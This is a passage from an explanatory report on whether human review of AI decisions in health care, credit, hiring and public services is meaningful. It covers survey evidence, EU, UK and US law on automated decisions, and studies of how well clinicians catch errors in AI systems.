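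The patients filled in these questionnaires between February and November 2023, and much of the other evidence is at least as old. *Barriers and Facilitators to Patient Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a systematic review, includes several studies from 2024 whose patients answered in 2021 or 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot. A newer study, *Patient attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Jordanian Healthcare* (Al-Dabbas, Khandakji and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 500 hospital patients in three Jordanian governorates about trust, privacy, human interaction and their readiness to use AI-supported care. Because it surveyed patients only once, it can describe their attitudes but can't isolate the effect of having a human decide.

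The age of a survey matters less if attitudes are stable, and there is some sign that they are. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in November 2024 to 72 per cent in summer 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share confident that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46 per cent. But confidence fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans, so an old survey could still give the right average but misstate who holds which view.

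### A human decider compared with other safeguards

Studies of government decisions find the same broad preference as the patient surveys. In the three UK studies in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI to advise these people rather than decide alone, but didn't want to exclude it entirely.

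Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, measured how much this preference matters compared with others. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose repeatedly between two options whose features vary at random. Each feature's effect on the choices shows how much it matters to people. In December 2019, a panel of 2,143 UK residents compared five pairs of systems for deciding on work visas and five pairs for issuing residents' parking permits. The researchers told some respondents that officials had little discretion over who got a parking permit, and told the others that officials had a lot.

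An administrator processed the application in every system, but the algorithm made 100, 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the decision. The table shows how many percentage points more or less likely respondents were to choose a system when one feature changed and the others varied at random.

| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
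| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Applicants lose the possibility of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Information about the algorithm becomes unavailable | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |

People accepted AI more readily when a human had a larger share of the decision, but accuracy, cost and appeals all mattered more. Of the three effects in the top row, only the one for visas is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Horvath and colleagues also count the 3-point rise for parking as evidence in favour of human involvement, using a looser 10 per cent level. The human share had even less effect on how fair people thought the systems were, and for parking the researchers detected no effect on fairness.

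The size of these effects depends on the range of values that the researchers choose. A large effect from raising accuracy from 80 to 99 per cent is unsurprising, because it cuts errors from 20 in every 100 decisions to one. But even a rise from 80 to 90 per cent made people 8 points more likely to choose a visa system, twice the effect of raising the human share from zero to three-quarters.

The experiment also tests whether people want a human involved to catch mistakes. If they do, human involvement should matter more when the algorithm gets one decision in five wrong than when it gets one in a hundred. Horvath and colleagues found little sign of this. For visas, the benefit of a 75 per cent human share differed by only 2 points between the least and most accurate algorithms, well within the margin of error. Human involvement also didn't reliably make up for the lack of an appeal. Either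 respondents wanted a human for some other reason, or they didn't think through how the features would combine while comparing two columns of a table.

Respondents were 9 to 12 percentage points more likely to choose a system if its decisions could be appealed. This effect was at least twice as large as that of giving humans the largest share in the decision. It supports the earlier argument that a person who can reopen a decision may matter more than one who approves it. Respondents weren't told who would hear the appeal, but they may well have imagined a person.

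Support for disclosure depends on how researchers ask about it. About three-quarters of Rutgers respondents wanted it, yet making information about the algorithm available on request raised support among Horvath's respondents by only 3 to 5 points. This is partly because the two studies asked about different kinds of disclosure. Rutgers asked whether people should be told that AI was evaluating them, whereas Horvath's respondents already knew that and were choosing whether the public could find out how it worked. Poll respondents could also agree to a requirement without giving anything up, while the experiment made people weigh it against money and accuracy.

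In the Rutgers survey, 59 per cent wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks, and 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The 59 per cent can't be compared directly with the 34 per cent who would let AI assist with hiring, because the figures come from different questions. Neither Horvath and colleagues nor Robertson and colleagues varied how strictly the state regulated the AI, so their experiments can't show whether regulation would reassure people more than a human decider does. Consent may also matter. In *Listening to Patients’ Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, about 65 per cent were comfortable with AI using their health data with their consent, while 53 per cent were uncomfortable with it using de-identified data without consent.

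### Which decisions, and where

In Pickering and colleagues' surveys in the UK and Japan, support for AI fell as decisions became more complex or left more to judgement. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* found that people consider AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. Horton's *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) reports a poll of more than 2,000 British adults for the charity Nesta, in which 38 per cent were comfortable with AI in the health service but only 28 per cent in policing.

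In Horvath's parking experiment, respondents seemed to want less human involvement when decisions called for more judgement. They leaned towards the largest human share when officials had little discretion, but the most popular human share was only 25 per cent when officials had a lot, although this preference too passes only the looser test. Perhaps respondents feared that officials with more discretion would play favourites.

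Other research makes that explanation plausible. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a study in which people judged how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring by AI or by human recruiters. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, said that once people can imagine AI as an alternative, they may start to question whether a human decision is always best. Promising that an official will decide doesn't reassure someone who expects officials to be prejudiced.

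Regional differences are smaller than one might expect. A majority on every continent in Busch's survey wanted physicians to make the final decision with AI's help, from 66.9 per cent in Asia to 79.9 per cent in Australia. However, responses varied substantially between hospitals, so these figures may partly reflect which hospitals took part. On AI in government, Pickering and colleagues found higher baseline support in Japan than in the UK but also more caution, while British opinion divided more along ideological lines. In both countries, people who trusted government more also tended to be more accepting of AI.

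Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of people in Singapore trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 per cent in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. People who don't expect the state to keep AI in check may attach more importance to a doctor or official whom they can see. They may also distrust the official for the same reasons they distrust the state, and these surveys don't show which reaction is more common.

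### What people would do, and what they would think of a nominal reviewer

Nearly all of this evidence is about what people say they would prefer, which often differs from what they do. Almost half of Americans who use AI every day told Rutgers researchers that it worries them. Some have little choice, since 31 per cent of employed adults said their job requires AI. Patients often have no choice, because a hospital can adopt AI without asking them. A patient who goes ahead with her scan has accepted the AI in the sense of going along with it, whatever preference she would give in a survey.

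People could also accept AI more readily in practice than the surveys suggest. Robertson and colleagues suspect that real patients would follow their doctor's advice more readily than people reading a story do. Experience of a particular product can also change opinions. Nesta ran workshops on Magic Notes, which transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings, and 74 per cent of participants concluded that its benefits outweighed its risks. In Nesta's poll, by contrast, 41 per cent had called AI dangerous and did not want the public sector to use it. The workshop participants had time to discuss the product, which was also much less threatening than "AI" in general.

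In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people carry out tasks at a simulated self-service kiosk for public services, varying the stakes and how the work was divided between humans and AI. Participants could react to using a system, not just to a description of one. Still, they knew they wouldn't lose their benefits over a mistake, and 43 people are too few for precise estimates.

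A larger gap in the evidence is that no published study seems to test how trust changes when people learn how little the human reviewer does. In a fairly simple test, researchers could tell all participants that a radiologist had approved an AI's reading of a scan, and then tell a randomly chosen half that she approves nearly all of the AI's readings after looking for a few seconds. The difference in trust between the two groups would show how much the reassurance of human approval depends on people imagining a more careful review.

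Two studies come close to the subject. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines how the make-up of the decision-makers affects whether the people subject to a decision think it fair. In Horvath's experiment, the lowest level of human involvement was an administrator who processed an application while the algorithm made 100 per cent of the decision. This is almost a rubber stamp, yet respondents were only 1 to 4 points less likely to choose it than a system where the human made most of the decision.

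Horvath's respondents knew from the start how large the human role was and were not misled about it, so their answers don't show that people accept a human who merely signs off on the AI's decision. A woman who learns after a missed tumour that the radiologist never looked at her scan also learns that the clinic misled her. She may react far more strongly than someone choosing between two parking schemes.

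## What does the law require of the human, and what changes when one is present?

Some laws on AI decisions require organisations that use AI for certain purposes to have a capable person oversee it, and penalise them for having no reviewer or an incompetent one. Other laws protect people against automated decisions, but the protections stop applying once a human takes part. This rewards an organisation for adding a reviewer, and the cheapest reviewer is one who approves everything.

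Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month and refuses 3,000 of them. If software decides alone and the law lets applicants contest a refusal, perhaps one in ten will do so. Hearing those 300 people for half an hour each takes the bank 150 hours. A clerk who spends 20 seconds on each of the 10,000 files and clicks to approve the software's decision needs only 56 hours. If her click counts as human involvement, the bank doesn't have to hear anyone. Nominal approval would then save the bank time and leave applicants worse off than if the software had openly decided alone. Courts and regulators can prevent this only by defining what counts as involvement.

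### The switch in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing someone a loan or a job can qualify. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

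Nearly all of this depends on the word "solely". Article 22 doesn't apply if a bank employee decides with help from software. If she refuses a man's loan, he can still see his data and have errors corrected under the rest of the GDPR, but he loses the specific right to contest the refusal. The rule makes sense if she considered his case, because he has already had what human intervention would give him. If she only clicked a button, he loses the right without anyone having considered his case.

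Official EU guidance bars organisations from "fabricating human involvement". Under this guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automatically generated profiles, without any actual influence on the result, doesn't count as human involvement. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but two rulings in 2023 were similarly strict.

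The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that employees of a specialist team in Kraków then made the decision. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal rejected it because Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber hadn't explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court treated the deactivations as solely automated, so the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind them.

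The ruling made it harder for companies to benefit from nominal human review, because a company that relied on human involvement had to substantiate it. The drivers could hardly have proved what happened in an office in Kraków. But the ruling helps only people who suspect that the review was nominal and can afford to go to court. The man who was refused a loan may have no reason to doubt a letter that says an employee assessed his application.

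### A score that decides before the human does

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered another way of avoiding Article 22 in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

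The court divided Article 22 into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The second condition was easily met because SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, meaning that software used data about the woman to evaluate personal aspects of her. The third depended on how the bank used the result. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court concluded that a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

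The court looked past the bank because otherwise neither company would have to tell the woman why she couldn't borrow money. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain a score whose calculation it didn't know. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies whether or not the person invokes her right.

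Uber's reviewers had not shown that they did much. A bank employee might open every file, think about it and still follow the score nearly every time because she has little else to go on. Under the SCHUFA ruling, her effort doesn't stop the score from being an automated decision. The court's test resembles Baum and Laux's question of whether a person could have reached the same judgement without the system, but it concerns how strongly the person relies on the score, not what she is capable of.

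The ruling leaves open how much reliance is too much. An employee who departs from the score in one case in 50 probably draws strongly on it, while one who departs from it in one case in three may not. But agreement alone is a poor measure, because a careful employee will often agree with a very accurate score for good reasons. A court would also have to look at what else the employee considered and whether it could have changed her mind.

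The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning could apply to other scores, such as a ranking of job applicants that a recruiter follows. The Court of Justice made the resulting rights more useful in February 2025, in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that merely giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough.

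### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described the plan as a move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions.

That description is a little too strong. The Commission kept the same three grounds of contract, legal authorisation and consent, but recast the article as a list of cases in which organisations may automate decisions. The more important change was to the contract ground, which a bank could have relied on even if a human could have made the same decision. At present, if a human could make the decision, that is a reason to doubt that automation is "necessary" for the contract. Under the proposal, the bank in the example would have needed its clerk less,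 because it could more easily have automated loan decisions openly. Applicants would have kept their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

The first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, deleted the amendment and left Article 22 unchanged, according to *Assessment of the first draft* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article in the German online magazine Netzpolitik, reported the same deletion in February 2026 but called the draft only a first signal, since governments still had to discuss it.

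By June the Council presidency had presented five compromise texts, and the latest changed fourteen articles of the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October. SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, lists the mandate's main changes to the GDPR, including rules on pseudonymised data, scientific research and the use of sensitive data in AI systems. Article 22 appears neither in that list nor in White's report, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Its absence is consistent with the deletion having survived but doesn't confirm it, because a short summary can leave out a smaller amendment.

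The current Article 22 remains in force. The Council can't begin negotiating the final text until the European Parliament has its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects that position in February 2027. Parliament could still support the Commission's version of Article 22 or propose another.

### From prohibition to safeguards in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have replaced the old Article 22. Under the new rules, organisations may generally automate significant decisions, so long as they give the people affected certain safeguards. For a man refused a loan, the two systems compare as follows:

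| Situation | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone refuses the loan | The bank must show that automation was necessary for a contract, that a law authorised it or that he explicitly consented | The bank needs only an ordinary lawful basis for using his data, such as its legitimate interests |
| His rights after such a refusal | In contract and consent cases, he can obtain human intervention, give his view and contest the refusal | The bank must inform him about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it |
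| A human was meaningfully involved in the refusal | Article 22 does not apply | The new safeguards do not apply |

UK law still restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. A hospital that wanted software alone to decide whether a woman needs further tests would need either her explicit consent or both a sufficient basis in contract or law and a substantial public interest. The change therefore matters more for loan applicants than for women having mammograms.

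The new UK rules weaken one motive for adding a nominal reviewer, because a bank no longer needs a clerk to escape a prohibition. Another motive remains, because the rules require the bank to inform refused applicants and hear their objections only when no human is meaningfully involved. An applicant may therefore get a human decider but lose the chance to appeal. In Horvath and colleagues' experiment, the chance to appeal mattered more to people than having a human decide.

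Under Article 22A, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. If a credit score almost settles the outcome, the clerk's involvement is less likely to count as meaningful. Article 22D lets the government make regulations specifying that certain kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to close a loophole or to declare a weak form of review sufficient.

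The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. The guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), applies the safeguards to decisions that both lack meaningful human involvement and have a legal or similarly significant effect. An organisation must apply this test itself even if it buys its software from a vendor.

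The ICO's older guidance on AI explains what a reviewer has to do. She must actively check the system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely, and she needs the authority and competence to go against it. She should weigh and interpret the recommendation, and consider the data behind it and other relevant factors. A clerk who spends 20 seconds on a file could hardly meet these conditions, whatever her job title, and one who has ten minutes might also fail if her manager has told her never to depart from the score.

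In June 2026 the ICO was still consulting on the new draft and had not withdrawn the previous version. It plans to use the finished guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### American switches

US law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some narrower laws work in a similar way. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, certain software that advises doctors is not a medical device, so its provider doesn't need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear or approve it before sale. The exemption for clinical decision support has four conditions:

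1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The woman's mammogram software fails the first condition even if a radiologist signs the report. But a program that reads a patient's record, suggests a drug and shows the doctor the guideline behind it may qualify. For programs that qualify, Congress in effect let a capable human reader replace the regulator's review.

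This condition is harder to abuse than a bare requirement for a human signature, because the software must give the doctor something to check. But it concerns only what the provider intends and makes possible, so the software would keep its exemption even if a doctor never opened the guideline. In guidance from 2022, the FDA recognised part of this problem and regarded urgent decisions as unsuitable for the exemption, because a doctor in an emergency may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

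Until January 2026, the FDA expected software exempt from its device rules to give a doctor several options. It then revised its guidance and now says it doesn't intend to enforce those rules against software that offers only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That is sensible if the alternative is to pad the list with bad options, but the doctor may have only her own judgement to compare the recommendation with.

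New York City's Local Law 144 regulates hiring software according to how much weight an employer gives it. An employer that uses an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for race and gender bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

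The city's rules define the phrase narrowly. An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached by other means. An employer that counts a software score for 40 per cent, an interview for 40 per cent and experience for 20 per cent appears to fall outside the law, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. But if the same score decides who gets an interview, the employer should be covered, because it relies on the score alone at that stage.

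Outsiders can rarely see which of these describes an employer. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found published audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Wright and colleagues point out that the roughly 95 per cent without published audits didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether their tools are covered. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may use no such software, or may have concluded that its recruiters have enough say for the law not to apply. They call this result "null compliance" because a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer has complied.

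The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Most hiring software may pass this test, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that a human really makes its decisions and that it therefore need not publish the audit. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may help explain the high ratios.

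The European rules that depend on whether a human is involved have the same weakness. A bank decides for itself whether its clerk is meaningfully involved, and applicants who receive no notice of an automated decision can't tell whether the bank was right. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring every organisation that uses software to help make these decisions to disclose it, including those that claim a human decides. They could then investigate that claim.

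In September 2026, California enacted a law on firing by AI alone. Whether a rule against AI-only dismissals protects workers depends on how much a manager must do before a decision no longer counts as the AI's alone. An earlier bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, used two thresholds. It would have barred employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relied *primarily* on one, a human reviewer would have had to gather and consider other relevant information. The second threshold matters because a manager who only signs the software's decision might avoid the ban on sole reliance while still relying primarily on the software.

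### The duty in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, imposes duties on providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. These don't lapse when a human takes part. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
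- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a hospital or bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This comes close to making Porter and colleagues' test of a fairly assigned role a legal duty, which a hospital could breach even if its radiologist never complained.

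Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require a human to make or approve each decision. It may be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to intervene. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, where at least two competent people must normally verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. The Act mostly leaves open whether a human has the final say, although politicians often present it as keeping humans in charge.

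For this reason, an organisation can meet its duty under the AI Act and still take a solely automated decision under the GDPR. If a bank's credit software refuses loans by itself while a trained employee watches the overall pattern and can shut the software down, the bank's oversight may satisfy the AI Act. But nobody considered the man's application, so he keeps his rights under Article 22 of the GDPR. If the employee instead judges every application properly, Article 22 may no longer apply, but the bank's duties under the AI Act remain.

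Some of those duties benefit the man directly. The deployer must tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. If a decision based on such a system's output has a significant adverse effect on someone, Article 86 also lets that person ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither provision requires the decision to be solely automated, so both still apply when a clerk is involved. They cover credit scoring and recruitment, for example, but not a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

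The EU had planned to apply the first of these rules in August 2026 but postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, which would include much diagnostic software. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act covers systems placed on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

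### Why a human doesn't make a system low-risk

The draft guidelines, which the Commission published for consultation in May 2026, also explain how to decide whether a system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo an independent assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. Neither criterion depends on whether a person approves the output.

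Human involvement therefore doesn't remove high-risk status. Many of the uses listed in Annex III already involve a human decision-maker, such as software that helps judges research and interpret the law. If a human's presence were enough for an exemption, much of the list would have no effect.

The provider also can't avoid its duties through careful wording. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system's intended purpose depends on everything the provider supplies, including instructions and sales materials. Suppose a company sells a general chatbot as suitable for any office task, but its terms of service forbid customers from using it to select employees. That exclusion won't help if the company's advertisements show the chatbot ranking job applicants. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a recruitment tool may take on the provider's duties. The guidelines aren't binding,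 and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Article 6(3) does contain an exemption, which is easy to confuse with an exemption for human review. An Annex III system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet one of four conditions:

| What the system does | Example |
|---|---|
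| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts incoming documents into categories |
| Improves the result of work that a human has already completed | Polishes the language of a finished report |
| Detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it | Checks whether a teacher's marks are out of line with her usual marking |
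| Performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Translates documents that an official will then assess |

The exemption depends on how much the software contributes, not on whether a person reviews its output afterwards. In the second and third examples, the human does her work first. A recruiter who approves a ranked list of applicants is in a different position, because the ranking has already influenced her, and reading it carefully doesn't change what the software contributed. The Act also denies the exemption to any Annex III system that profiles people, which rules out most software that scores applicants or borrowers.

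A provider can still exploit the exemption by describing a ranking as "preparatory", because it assesses its own system. It must document its reasons, however, and a regulator can later examine them. This part of the Act therefore has a similar problem of self-classification, but a provider can't avoid its requirements just by adding a nominal reviewer.

The duty also has weaknesses. The Act doesn't specify how many cases an overseer may handle in an hour or how many errors she should catch. Deployers could satisfy inspectors with training certificates and an override button, even if nobody ever uses the button. A statute also can't settle whether even well-trained overseers are able to do what Article 14 calls for, because that depends on human ability.

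### California's rule for insurers

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific about the human. It bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer that uses AI must also base its assessment on such individual information, not solely on data about groups of patients.

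If an insurer's software recommends refusing a woman a scan, a professional must therefore consider her case before the insurer can refuse, but the Act doesn't demand the same review for a recommendation to approve. This makes sense for patients, because a mistaken refusal may leave them without treatment, while the insurer bears most of the cost of a mistaken approval. It also focuses reviewers' time on the cases where patients have the most to lose.

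SB 1120 gives a patient more grounds for a challenge than a general requirement for human involvement would. Her lawyer can ask whether the reviewer was competent in the relevant field and what the reviewer read. A professional who signs refusals without opening the records hasn't considered the patient's history, so the insurer has broken the law even though a licensed person formally made the decision. But the law sets no minimum time for a review. A regulator would need evidence to show that a review was nominal, such as access logs showing which records the professional opened and for how long.

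## Can a reviewer catch the AI's mistakes?

A reviewer can read every record carefully and still miss the AI's mistakes. She can also overrule the AI when it was right. Whether her review leaves fewer errors than the AI would have made alone depends on how often she does each, and on how often the AI is wrong.

### The break-even point

Suppose the AI gets a fraction *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer catches and corrects a fraction *c* of those errors, but she also wrongly overturns a fraction *f* of the correct outputs. Per case, her review removes *e* × *c* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*, so it reduces errors only if

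*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The table applies this to 1,000 cases and a reviewer who wrongly overturns 2 per cent of correct outputs. The numbers are illustrative and give every error equal weight.

| AI error rate | Share of errors she catches | Errors before review | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 50 | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| 5% | 30% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
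| 1% | 100% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

When the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, this reviewer has to catch more than 38 per cent of its errors to reduce the total number of errors. When it is wrong in 1 per cent, she doubles the number of errors even if she catches every one of the AI's, because 1,000 cases contain only 10 errors to catch and 990 correct outputs that she might overturn. To break even, she would have to overturn no more than about 1 per cent of the correct outputs.

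The better the AI is, the more reluctant a reviewer should be to overrule it. But a reluctant reviewer lets more errors through, unless she is good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

The result can change if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose the ten errors in the last row are missed tumours, and the reviewer's 20 errors are calling healthy women back for another scan. Most people would accept 20 needless appointments to find ten tumours. Multiplying each side of the inequality by the harm done by its kind of error accounts for this. The adjustment can also make review look worse than the error count alone suggests, as when software wrongly clears ten people of benefit fraud and an official wrongly accuses 20 others.

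The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who spots an error replaces it with the right answer. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one.

A reviewer's general skill is a poor guide to *c*, which depends on how well she does on the cases the AI gets wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors who work with large language models, argues that a second reader improves safety only if she doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. For example, an AI might miss 50 of 1,000 scans that show tumours, while a radiologist reading alone would miss 200. If her misses are unrelated to the AI's, she will catch 40 of its 50. If the AI's 50 are all faint tumours that she would miss too, she will catch none, although she finds 80 per cent of tumours overall.

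A reviewer and an AI can make the same mistakes when the reviewer supplies the AI's data. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI tool running. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on the operator, since the angle and pressure of the probe affect the image that the software receives. A poor image can lead both the operator and the software to a wrong conclusion. The operators' biopsy recommendations were right 69.8 per cent of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2 per cent afterwards. Five patients are too few to say much about thyroid scans in general.

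### A failing AI that few doctors noticed

Under the EU's AI Act, overseers are expected to notice system malfunctions. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice them. They asked 48 participants to listen to 40 recorded heartbeats and classify each as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation to help. They describe all 48 as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

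The researchers told everyone that the AI had been right 96 per cent of the time in earlier testing, but they had edited its recommendations so that it got steadily worse. It was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also played the sound of one recording while the screen showed the pattern of another, as a further clue.

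The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten cases to 58 per cent in the last, in which every AI recommendation was wrong. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

In the first block, participants made the other kind of mistake, overruling the AI when it was right. The AI alone would have scored 90 per cent, and participants lost about 9 percentage points by overruling it. They must have wrongly overturned at least 9.5 per cent of its correct recommendations, nearly five times the rate in the illustration above, and more if they also caught some of its errors.

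In the last block, all of the AI's recommendations were wrong, so the participants' accuracy, 58 per cent, was also the share of the AI's errors they caught. Someone guessing at random would have caught about 50 per cent.

In the three later blocks, participants did better than the AI alone but worse than people without it. Schlicker and colleagues point out that either comparison could be used to judge whether oversight succeeds. The right one depends on the alternative to oversight. If a hospital would otherwise let the software decide alone, it gains from having these reviewers when the software fails. But if its doctors could make the diagnosis themselves, it would do better to switch the software off, provided somebody notices the failure.

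Older research supports the same conclusion. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of many experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them where the AI was better. This weakens the usual case for human review, because organisations are keenest to adopt AI where it outperforms their staff.

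### Forming a view first

A natural remedy is to make the reviewer decide before she sees the AI's answer. The Royal College of Radiologists wants trainees to be able to hide the AI's marks so that they can do this. Psychologists call the technique cognitive forcing. In the heartbeat experiment, half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer.

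Judging before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The gap may be partly chance, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, but it doesn't support the idea that judging first protects people. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites an earlier trial, from 2014, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

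Participants who judged each heartbeat before seeing the AI's answer could still do the task in the last block, where their first answers were about as accurate as in the first block. But they then gave up correct answers to agree with the AI. Each heartbeat was either normal or abnormal, and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so every switch to its answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

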